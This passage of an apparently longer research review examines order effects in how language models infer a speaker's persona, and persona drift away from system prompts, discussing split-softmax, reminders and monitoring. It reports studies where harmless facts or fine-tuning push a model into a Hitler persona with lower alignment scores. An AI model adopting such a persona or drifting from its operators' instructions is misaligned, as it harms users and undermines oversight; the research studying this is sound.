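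In a second experiment, Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses with five encoding schemes. Without positional encoding, the variance between orders was about 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is zero apart from rounding error. With the other four schemes, it was between 10<sup>−8</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup>. They conclude that order sensitivity is a property of the encoding, not of the transformer architecture.

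That conclusion is too strong. Without positional encoding, these networks pooled the information from all the tosses in a way that gives the same result in any order. The near-zero variance follows from this design, so it can't show what a causal mask would do in a chat model. Wu and colleagues' masked networks, which also had no positional encoding, are better evidence, and they did favour the first position.

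The four schemes that did use positional encoding may be more informative. If the variances in the two experiments are comparable, even the largest variance among these four was thousands of times smaller than that of Qwen2.5 7B under normal numbering. A network can evidently learn to mostly ignore position numbers, at least when it trains only on coin tosses rather than, as a language model does, on text in which order usually matters.

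A large model may still be sensitive to order without positional encoding. Kimi K3 has no positional encoding, but Rizwan and colleagues explain that 69 of its 93 layers keep a running summary that decays over time, and this decay gives the model information about order.

Models may also use order to find facts in their context. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." When the question changed from Alice to Bob, the model's internal state changed in nearly the same way whatever the names were, so the change corresponded to "the second fact" rather than to "Bob". Zhou then calculated such changes from some lists and added them to the model's state while it answered questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen2.5 7B switched to the fact in the corresponding position 84% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 54% and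 Llama 3.1 8B 36%.

The first fact was the easiest to reach in this way, while the representations of later positions were closer together. The effect depended on the order of the facts, not the number of tokens between them. If a model finds a speaker's remarks in the same way, the first remark could have an advantage even in a short conversation.

### Predictions for speaker inference

A model with these biases would weight a speaker's remarks like any other text, by their position and their distance from the end of the prompt, regardless of whether the speaker could have changed. So in the earlier test, specifying a single author in the prompt would not change an order effect caused by such a bias.

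Another test is to insert neutral text, such as a page of legal boilerplate, between a user's remarks and the question. The boilerplate contains no information about the user, so it shouldn't change a coherent reader's conclusion, but it could change that of a model whose attention decays with distance. If the model instead locates remarks by the order in which they were mentioned, the boilerplate should have less effect than an equal length of text that states new facts.

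These mechanisms can produce different biases in different models. The mask favours early text, residual connections and most positional encodings favour recent text, and training can strengthen either tendency. This could explain why some models showed primacy in judgements and others recency, but because the explanation allows both results, neither supports it much. A stricter test would measure a model's bias on neutral text, then use it to predict how the model will weigh early and late remarks about a speaker.

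A chat usually begins with the system prompt, not the user's first message, so a bias towards the first tokens would favour the developer's instructions. After a long system prompt, the user's opening remark could fall in the neglected middle of the context.

Training can make positional bias hard to distinguish from reasonable updating. Recent text may be more useful for prediction partly because speakers and topics change, so a learned preference for it could be sensible on average. The preference becomes an error when the speaker clearly hasn't changed.

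## Order effects when the evidence is about a persona

Several experiments have found that language models accumulate evidence about a persona, and a simple Bayesian formula often fits how their beliefs change. But most of these experiments add more evidence for the same persona instead of reordering a fixed set of remarks, so they reveal little about the effect of order.

### Adding examples of one persona

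Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled prompts with invented exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant would say a given statement, and the assistant answers yes or no in character. Models rarely voice these characters by default. They include a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. After 0 to 128 of these exchanges, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer a new question in character. The in-character answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so a general preference for "yes" can't explain the results.

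The researchers mainly used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but also tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an in-character answer stayed low at first, then rose quickly and levelled off near 100%. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few examples.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve with a formula for the log-odds of the persona after $N$ examples:

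$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})}=b+kN^{1-\alpha}+am$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, $k$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly additional examples lose their effect. The last term covers steering, in which the researchers add a vector with strength $m$ to the network's activations to push it towards the persona.

Some invented values show why the curve is S-shaped. With $b=-4$, $k=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and no steering, the probability of the persona is 2% with no examples, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. The log-odds rise smoothly, but the probability changes fastest in the middle. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds, the probability reaches 50% after 9 examples instead of 16.

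The researchers fitted the formula with some steering strengths left out, then predicted the model's answers at those strengths. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale, but not that the order of the examples makes no difference. For each number of examples, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and averaged the results before fitting, which would hide most order effects. The sequences also contained different examples, so even the unaveraged results would mix the effect of order with that of which examples were drawn.

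Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits average behaviour better than it fits the raw data. They compare this to findings that people's judgements can be optimal on average even if individual judgements aren't. Chlon and colleagues reached a similar view of language models using coin tosses and quiz questions.

### Why a one-sided curve can't reveal order effects

Every example in these prompts favours the same persona. If two examples are equally strong evidence for it, swapping them leaves the total evidence unchanged, however much weight the model gives to each position.

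The table shows three imaginary readers who start with even odds on a persona. Each follows the formula with $\alpha=0.5$, and a single example multiplies the odds by 10. They weight the examples differently, but their total weight after four examples is the same.

| Reader | Weights, first example to last | Four examples for the persona | Two for, then two against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
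| Primacy | 1.00, 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Recency | 0.27, 0.32, 0.41, 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The three readers would also match after any other number of one-sided examples, so their curves would be identical. Only mixed evidence separates them, and Bigelow and colleagues used no mixed evidence in their persona prompts. Their formula depends on the number of examples, not their order, so it assumes the order-invariance that a permutation test would check.

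The curve's flattening is also ambiguous. An exact Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would have $\alpha=0$, and the log-odds would grow in proportion to $N$. Slower growth could mean the model loses old evidence or stops responding to new evidence. It could also be reasonable, because a tenth callous answer adds little evidence beyond the first nine.

Another problem is that long lists push the probability close to its maximum. A substantial order effect, such as one that moved the log-odds from 4 to 6, would raise the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

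### Reading the persona from a model's internal activity

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) used a model's internal activity to measure its belief about a persona. They first averaged the activity over statements by each of three personas to get a typical vector for each one. They then gave the model prompts that listed up to 128 other statements by one of the personas and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They described the activity at the end of each prompt as a mixture of the three vectors, with weights that sum to one.

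In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

Yan and colleagues treat the persona as a hidden task and its statements as samples from that task. If the samples are independent once the persona is fixed, as in de Finetti's theorem, the order of the statements shouldn't matter. But the analysis assumes this independence instead of testing it. Each prompt also contains statements from only one persona, so the resulting curve has the same limitation as the one from Bigelow and colleagues.

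The weights may not be probabilities either. If each statement were 3% more probable from the correct persona than from either of the others, an exact Bayesian would give the correct persona a probability of 0.95 after 128 independent statements. Real statements are probably much stronger evidence. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no exact posterior for comparison and call this part of their evidence qualitative.

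Stronger evidence came from small transformers trained on artificial data, where the exact posterior is known and the weights followed it closely. In one task, the network saw rolls of a biased die and had to infer which of three dice had produced them. By the end of a long sequence, the identity of the die and the latest roll accounted for 97.5 to 99.6% of the variation in the network's internal activity, depending on the layer. The order of the earlier rolls could therefore have had only very little influence, although by then the evidence for the right die was overwhelming.

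When Yan and colleagues trained a network on balanced brackets, where order matters, its internal activity represented the sequence in detail. Small transformers can evidently learn either to ignore order or to preserve it, depending on their training data.

### Separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, working in the Winter 2026 round of the MATS research programme, combined evidence for two personas in one prompt. They began with just one persona, giving Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, facts about Adolf Hitler as questions and first-person answers, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border." Each fact was harmless and didn't identify Hitler by itself. They then asked the model for its name, year of birth and other personal details.

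The model answered as Hitler half the time when given about six facts, and almost always when given 15. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions, about topics such as gender roles and ruling the world, also fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 entries. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the evidence has to point to a coherent character that the model learned about in training.

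They also report that the model sometimes shows awareness that it is imitating someone. It may then have inferred that the user wants it to play Hitler, rather than that Hitler is the speaker. In either case, a coherent reader's conclusion shouldn't depend on the order of a shuffled list of facts.

In the mixed experiment, half of the entries were tagged facts about Hitler, and the other half were untagged, ordinary assistant answers such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". The model answered as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the final question had the same tags, but stayed closer to the normal assistant when it had none. When the researchers tagged the assistant answers instead, the pattern reversed.

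The position of the entries can't explain this difference, because the same list produced either persona, depending on the tags around the question. The result fits partial exchangeability, with tagged and untagged text in place of the two speakers. Swapping two tagged entries or two untagged entries shouldn't change the conclusion, but moving a tag from one entry to another can.

Reversing the tags showed that their placement matters, but nobody shuffled the entries within each group. Berczi and colleagues report the ratio of the two kinds of entry but not their arrangement. The experiment wouldn't detect even a strong recency effect among the tagged entries, since they all support the same persona. A model could also produce these results by imitating passages in the same format as the question, without inferring who is speaking.

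### When a strong prior looks like primacy

Berczi and colleagues also tested contrary evidence against a persona already trained into a model's weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (April 2025) on facts about Hitler, then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant answers recovered 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the assistant answers recovered only 14%.

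The researchers describe the persona as "crystallising", which suggests that earlier evidence made the model less responsive to later evidence, but a model that responded equally at both stages would behave in much the same way. If the contrary answers always divided the odds on Hitler by eight, a probability of 71% would fall to 23%, a drop of about two thirds, while a probability of 99% would fall only to 93%. The comparison with the recovery figures is rough because they measure alignment rather than identity. An experiment on order should still compare log-odds, because a strong prior can look like a primacy effect on the probability scale.

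In another version, the model learned to answer as Hitler only when the prompt contained a tag. Contrary answers with the tag reduced the rate of Hitler answers from 60% to 0%, while contrary answers without it raised the rate to 72%. Berczi and colleagues argue that untagged evidence updates only the belief about untagged text. That would explain why the rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. If each figure comes from 100 answers, as in their main experiment, the rise could be due to chance.

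### Evidence that arrives over several turns

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven open models from 2024 infer a user's type during a conversation. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

In one task, a user belongs to one of four types, such as people who like dark thrillers or people who like family films. The model receives each type's average rating for 50 films, with the titles replaced by labels, and then the user's own ratings one at a time. After each rating, the researchers measured the probabilities the model gave to the four types and calculated their distance from an exact Bayesian posterior, from 0 (identical) to 100 (completely different). The average distance was 61 for the two smallest models and 45 for Llama 70B. Some distance was inevitable, because the posterior was calculated from each type's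 full distribution of ratings, while the models received only the averages.

Better inference about the user did not lead to better predictions. Llama 3B's probabilities for the user's rating of a new film were at a distance of 28 from the Bayesian's, and Llama 70B's were at a distance of 53.

The films appeared in the same order for every user, so the effect of a film's position is confounded with the effect of the film itself. After each rating, the researchers also inserted the model's latest guess about the user's type as its reply, and the guess stayed in the conversation. A guess contains no new information about the user, but a model might still treat it as evidence, much as the models in the study by Falck and colleagues could be swayed by data they had invented. An early wrong guess could then have a lasting influence even if the model weighed all the ratings equally.

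In a second task, simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a diagnosis of their own. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned about 80% probability to the correct style, compared with 25% for random guessing. The simulated patients responded to the model's replies, so their later messages were partly reactions. In any such conversation, it would be reasonable to give the first message some extra weight.

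Samanta and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5 3B the same 100 coin flips in the same order, split into messages of different sizes, and measured how far its predictions were from the Bayesian answer.

| Flips per message | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 18.2 |

Forgetting is a poor explanation for these differences, because every prompt stated the total number of heads and tails just before the question. The model's answer still depended on how the earlier flips were divided into messages. The gap between one message and many was smaller in larger models. Samanta and colleagues found no such effect when each message contained a complete item, such as one part of a story, so the effect may be weaker for a user's full sentences than for single coin flips.

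Replying between pieces of evidence can also change a model's conclusions. In a task about social conflicts, models were less likely to blame the narrator when they replied after each part of the story than when they only read the parts. Llama 3B told one apologetic person that they had done nothing wrong, although the evidence suggested otherwise, and this reassurance was then part of the text it read when making later judgements.

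### Which earlier turns a reply resembles

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, studied style rather than stated beliefs. They had 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 take over one side of existing two-person dialogues from the sixth turn. They compared the first generated reply with each of the five earlier turns on features such as length, common function words and names.

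On most features, the model's reply resembled the turns of the speaker it was playing more than the other speaker's turns. The original human replies had the same alternating pattern. This is further evidence that models track speakers separately, as partial exchangeability requires.

For names, the resemblance rose sharply at the final turn before the reply, more than in the human dialogues. The researchers interpret this as a recency bias. They suggest there may also be a primacy bias, because resemblance to the first turn was slightly higher for several features and datasets. But the turns were always in their original order. People answer the latest turn and often introduce the topic in the first, so both turns could be especially relevant regardless of position. The comparison with human replies partly controls for this, but shuffling the turns would be a better control where the dialogue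 allowed it.

Natural order causes a similar problem in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), which measured a model's estimate of a story's emotional tone after every sentence. A disaster followed by a rescue makes a happier story than a rescue followed by a disaster, so a coherent reader should respond to the order.

### Traces of an earlier personality

*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (Jia, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave the model instructions about its personality instead of having it infer one. The model was Qwen2.5-VL 7B, released in 2025, which accepts images as well as text. The researchers told it to adopt one extreme of a trait, held one round of dialogue, and then told it to adopt the opposite extreme. They tested switches in both directions.

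On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the model scored 4.0 for openness by default and 1.0 when told from the start to have low openness. When it was told to have high openness first and low openness later, it scored 2.3. The second instruction had most of the influence, but the first still had some effect.

The second instruction is meant to replace the first, so the two are not exchangeable and recency is the correct response. A model that followed the switch perfectly would score 1.0 in both cases. If the difference comes from the first instruction, the model is failing to discard outdated evidence, like the models that kept returning to old values in the earlier dialogue studies.

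But the switched conversation was also longer, and any extra text might have weakened the second instruction. Results on a test of visual hallucinations are equally ambiguous. Accuracy was 40.6% by default, 14.1% with an instruction to be highly extraverted, and 29.9% when an instruction to be introverted came before that one. Jia and colleagues attribute results like these to the joint influence of both personalities. Replacing the first instruction with a neutral one of the same length would test whether the first instruction's content matters.

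### A direct permutation test

These results come from adding evidence, relabelling it, dividing it into messages or replacing one instruction with another. A direct test of order would put the same set of persona-revealing remarks in different orders and compare the conclusions. It could work as follows:

1. Collect short remarks that make sense on their own and have about the same number of tokens. The questions from Bigelow and colleagues would be suitable if some of the answers were in character and others out of character.
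2. Measure the strength of each remark by showing it to the model alone and recording the change in log-odds between speakers A and B. Choose two remarks that favour A and two that favour B by about the same amount, so that the final probability stays away from 0 and 1.
3. Put the four remarks in all 24 possible orders, in a single message, with identical text before and after them. The whole block is then always the same distance from the question.
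4. Ask once, at the end, who wrote the remarks. Record the probabilities of the two answers, repeat the question with the answer options swapped, and average the log-odds.
5. Run every order with and without a note explaining that one person wrote all four remarks on separate occasions and that their order is random.
6. Repeat this with many sets of remarks and several pairs of speakers, and analyse the individual orders before averaging anything.

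The strengths of remarks measured separately may not add up when the remarks appear together. This isn't a serious problem, because the main comparison is between different orders of the same remarks, and a coherent reader should give the same answer for every order.

For tests with more than two possible speakers, Samanta and colleagues have a way to deal with a model's preference for certain answer positions. They rotate the list of options so that each one appears in every position once. Five options then need five versions of the question instead of the 120 needed to cover every possible order.

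The next table shows the probability of speaker A that each account predicts without the note. Each remark favours its speaker by 3 to 1, and the prior is even. The "possible switch" column uses exact Bayesian inference with a 10% chance of a new speaker between remarks, and gives the probability that A made the latest remark. The recency column applies a discount factor of 0.8 to older remarks, and the primacy column applies it to later ones. In the last column, the two middle remarks have 60% of the weight of the outer ones.

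| Order | One fixed speaker | Possible switch | Recency | Primacy | Weak middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A B A B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| A B B A | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| B A A B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| B A B A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| B B A A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who tried only A A B B and B B A A would miss a bias against the middle. That bias appears in A B B A and B A A B, where the recency and primacy accounts predict almost no effect. Testing all the orders therefore gives a better estimate of how much each position counts.

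Without the note, the predictions for a possible switch and for recency differ by at most three percentage points. The note should eliminate an order effect only if the effect comes from a possible switch. If the note only partly eliminated a model's order effect, the effect would probably come partly from an expectation that speakers change and partly from position bias.

The effect could be much smaller than in the table. A discount factor of 0.96, which reproduced one of the coin-flip results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gives 0.46 for A A B B and 0.54 for B B A A. Differences between sets of remarks could easily hide a gap of this size, so the two orders have to be compared within each set.

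Testing for the reinterpretation that Asch proposed requires an ambiguous remark, because clear remarks would not reveal it. An experimenter could add one, such as "I told my sister exactly what I thought of her plan", between a remark that suggests honesty and one that suggests cruelty. If the order effect appeared only with the ambiguous remark, reinterpretation would explain it better than a general position bias would.

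Another version could deliver the remarks in separate messages. In one condition, the assistant would reply "Noted" after each remark, and in another it would guess who was speaking. If order mattered only when the model guessed, the likely cause would be its own earlier guesses rather than how it weighs the user's remarks.

The same design could apply to a user, a quoted author or the assistant itself, but the assistant would need some adjustments. Post-training gives a model a strong prior in favour of its default character, so four remarks might leave the probability of another persona close to zero in every order. The experimenter could use more remarks or add steering, which worked like a change in the prior in experiments by Bigelow and colleagues. The evidence would also be the assistant's own earlier turns. The experimenter would have to put those turns in the prompt in advance, because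 the model would produce different remarks in each order if it wrote them itself.

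## The attention-decay account of persona drift

A system prompt that assigns a persona comes before everything else in a chat, so a model that loses early evidence should gradually lose the persona too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines persona drift as gradual movement away from the personality the model's provider specified, but most experiments study drift from a persona or instruction in the system prompt. The best-known explanation is attention decay, in which the system prompt gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows and so has less influence on the replies.

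Drift is still common in recent models. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a system prompt told Qwen3-8B to express a given concept. The share of replies that did so fluently fell from 91% to 71% over 20 turns of follow-up questions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy in following even a single instruction could fall by more than 11% as conversations got longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Most drifted, but by very different amounts, and one moved slightly in the opposite direction.

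### Two chatbots in conversation

The attention-decay account comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of the same chatbot their own system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was the agent under test. For example, the agent's prompt might be "Always reply in French", while the user's might ask for joyful replies.

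After the conversation, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the agent answer. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by the estimated probability that it was in French. The test answers never entered the conversation, so they couldn't remind the agent of its instructions.

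The researchers wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds: characters, languages, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. They call the effect instruction drift because only some of the prompts assign a character. On average across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

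The agent also gradually adopted the instructions in the user's system prompt, although it had seen only the user's messages. Less attention to its own prompt could explain why the agent stopped speaking French, but not why it became joyful. The user's messages must have influenced it as well.

To measure drift, *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated person questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" before and during a conversation, converts the answers to vectors and calculates the distance between them. Direct questions can miss some drift, however. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can still answer them in character after their spontaneous behaviour has drifted.

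### The share of attention on the system prompt

To investigate the cause, Li and colleagues measured how much attention went to the system prompt. When a model generates the token after position $t$, each attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) gives every earlier token $i$ a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$. If the system prompt has $s$ tokens, its share is

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\alpha_{t,i}$$

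Simple dilution would make this share fall. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would have a 10% share after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000. The decline would be smooth and wouldn't depend on who wrote the tokens. A 200-token reply starting at token 1,000 would reduce the share from 10% to 8.3%, and a user message of the same length would then reduce it to 7.1%.

In 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, the measured share instead stayed roughly level while the agent was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. The user's messages seemed to reduce the share much more than the agent's own text did.

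Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer. The vectors for the agent's tokens stay within roughly the same narrow range of directions as those of the system prompt, while the user's tokens can widen that range. They prove that enough random user tokens will almost certainly widen it to every possible direction. But the proof requires at least four tokens per dimension, or nearly 33,000 for LLaMA 2 70B, which accepts only 4,096. The theorems also don't cover how much attention each token receives, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

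Li and colleagues say that their observations show "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay. Even the evidence for co-occurrence is indirect, because they measured drift in the 70B chat model, while their main attention plot shows a single head of the 7B model. They also did not test whether conversations with a larger drop in attention had more drift. In a separate comparison, the chat version of the 7B model gave a larger share of its attention to the system prompt than the base version did, but that share still fell.

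### Split-softmax

If too little attention causes drift, forcing the model to attend more to the system prompt should reduce it. Split-softmax, the remedy Li and colleagues propose, replaces the prompt's share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha'_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for system-prompt tokens}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for all other tokens}\end{cases}$$

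The new weights still sum to one. A smaller $k$ has a stronger effect, and $k=1$ changes nothing. With $k=0.5$, a prompt's share of 10% rises to 32%, and a share of 1% rises to 10%. The prompt gets more attention at every length, but its share still falls as the conversation grows.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives in 16-turn conversations. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods made the model worse at other tasks, so the researchers also measured its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU mid-conversation.

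Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repeating the prompt or classifier-free guidance did, for the same loss of MMLU accuracy. It was most useful early in the conversation, whereas repeating the prompt worked better later. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but not in longer conversations. These comparisons used only five system prompts, in 20 ordered pairs.

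Later studies show that increasing a model's attention to part of its prompt doesn't always improve its responses. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) applied split-softmax to one relevant document among 20. Extra attention helped mainly in certain heads, and a strong boost across 600 heads reduced accuracy below the original level. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another attention method, SpotLight, that can make a model focus on an instruction instead of answering the user's question. A head's total attention to the prompt is therefore a crude measure of how well the model uses the prompt.

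The attention share remains a popular diagnostic. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) continuously tracks attention to the prompt and treats a decline as a sign that the model may stop following instructions. *HIPO* (2026) also measures attention to the system prompt, but cautions that attention weights do not strictly prove causation.

### Share and contribution

A falling share of attention doesn't show that a model is forgetting. When an exact Bayesian reasoner updates on new evidence, each earlier item becomes a smaller share of the total evidence but contributes as much to the conclusion as before.

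Suppose that each 100-token block of a chat, starting with the system prompt, raises or lowers the odds of a persona by a factor of 10. The table compares an exact Bayesian with a reader who multiplies the weight of older evidence by 0.95 with each new block. The last column gives the factor by which the system prompt still multiplies the odds.

| Reader | Text so far | Prompt's share of the evidence | Prompt's effect on the odds |
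|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1,000 tokens | 10% | ×10 |
| Exact | 10,000 tokens | 1% | ×10 |
| Discounting | 1,000 tokens | 7.9% | ×4.3 |
| Discounting | 10,000 tokens | 0.03% | ×1.01 |

The share falls for both readers, but only the discounting reader loses the evidence. For the exact reader, deleting the system prompt would divide the odds by 10 at either length.

A defender of the attention-decay account could reply that attention computes an average, not a sum, so an item with a smaller share contributes less. That is true, but later layers can convert averages back into totals, as in the transformer that Dudley and colleagues constructed. We can't tell from attention weights alone whether a chat model does this for its system prompt. In the coin-flip study by Gupta and colleagues, the amount of attention was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the model's estimate.

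*ContextEcho* also tested compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. If drift came only from the system prompt's shrinking share of attention, the shorter text should raise that share and undo the drift. Compaction did not reliably do so, which suggests that something else contributes, although the summary may have preserved whatever caused the drift.

*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) asked models to reproduce earlier instructions. GPT-4o averaged 0.82 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match, and 61% of its answers scored 1. It still often failed to follow the instructions. Since it could largely reproduce them when asked, memory loss alone does not explain the failures.

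### Measuring a prompt's remaining influence

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's contribution more directly by running small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on pairs of inputs with different prompts but the same human-written text after them. Any remaining difference in a model's internal activity must come from the prompts.

After $t$ tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ around 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers of the trained models. At $\alpha=0.6$, the difference falls to about a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. The prompt's contribution therefore falls, but more slowly than its share would under uniform attention.

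Some of this decline may be reasonable, because the later text consisted of Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts, and a good predictor would have little use for the prompts there. But relevance can't be the whole explanation. Untrained networks, which have learned nothing about which text is relevant, showed the same kind of decay, though it was slower in the deeper layers.

Xiang then boosted attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with the length of the text. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long passage just after the prompt. The table shows the results for one of the deepest layers of Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher values are worse.

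| Boost | α, prompt boosted | α, placebo | Perplexity, prompt boosted | Perplexity, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Half strength | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| Full strength | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the decay much more than the placebo did. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that diluted attention reduces a prompt's influence, at least in small models. Boosting the prompt also reduced predictive accuracy more than the placebo did at the same strength, as one would expect when the prompt is irrelevant to what follows.

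Xiang concludes that attention weights are a misleading measure of influence. In trained networks, much of the attention goes to attention sinks, which carry no information specific to the prompt.

A test closer to ordinary drift gave less support to the dilution account. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, while the user wrote eight messages in English asking for the next chapter of a story. Each condition had 32 conversations.

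| Boost to the system prompt | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Weak, growing with length | 84% |
| Weak, constant | 84% |
| Stronger, growing with length | 91% |
| Stronger, constant | 88% |

If dilution caused the drift, a boost that grew with the conversation should have worked better than a constant one of the same average strength, but it showed no clear advantage. All of these differences could be due to chance, so the test can't rule out a benefit from the growing boost. It also doesn't show that longer conversations required a stronger boost.

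An instruction can also keep influencing a model through the text the model has already written. After 512 tokens of free writing, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, although the prompt's direct influence had been fading. Once a model has started writing in French, its own French text makes it more likely to continue in French. A persona could likewise persist through the assistant's earlier replies.

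Those replies may not fully replace the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) removed a persona from the system level while leaving it in the conversation. It describes system-level placement as a particularly robust anchor, without which the persona's continuity depends on the interaction that follows. Models are trained to give system prompts special authority, so a persona in the system prompt is not equivalent to the same evidence in a chat message.

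### Reminders and their timing

Reminding a model of its persona is easier than changing its attention, and it works with commercial models whose weights are private. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*. Leins and colleagues report that the tested remedies improved compliance by up to 79%.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested goal reminders on models playing customers with goals, such as booking a flight. They measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. Without reminders, the divergence levelled off within about ten turns. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the divergence, although it sometimes rose again. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reminders reduced the estimated long-run divergence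 from 20.4 to 17.6.

The levelling off seems to count against the idea that drift keeps growing as attention falls, but ten turns is short, and two different models would disagree even without drift. Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift has a restoring force, because divergence tended to fall after it was high. Random noise around a constant level would produce the same pattern, since an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one.

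The largest test of reminders is a September 2026 study by Leins and colleagues. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD symptoms who told a friend, played by DeepSeek, about their day at school. The study had 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, split evenly across six conditions.

After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest four turns on 18 ADHD symptoms, without seeing the persona. The total could range from 0 to 54. The researchers compared three kinds of reminder:

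- the full persona description again
- two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt
- a new instruction from a monitoring model, which compared the student's recent symptoms with those at the start and explained what to correct

The first two reminders came either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting level. The third came only when the score had moved that far. The last column of the table shows how much each reminder reduced the rate of decline after turn 8.

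| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drift detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction, when drift detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

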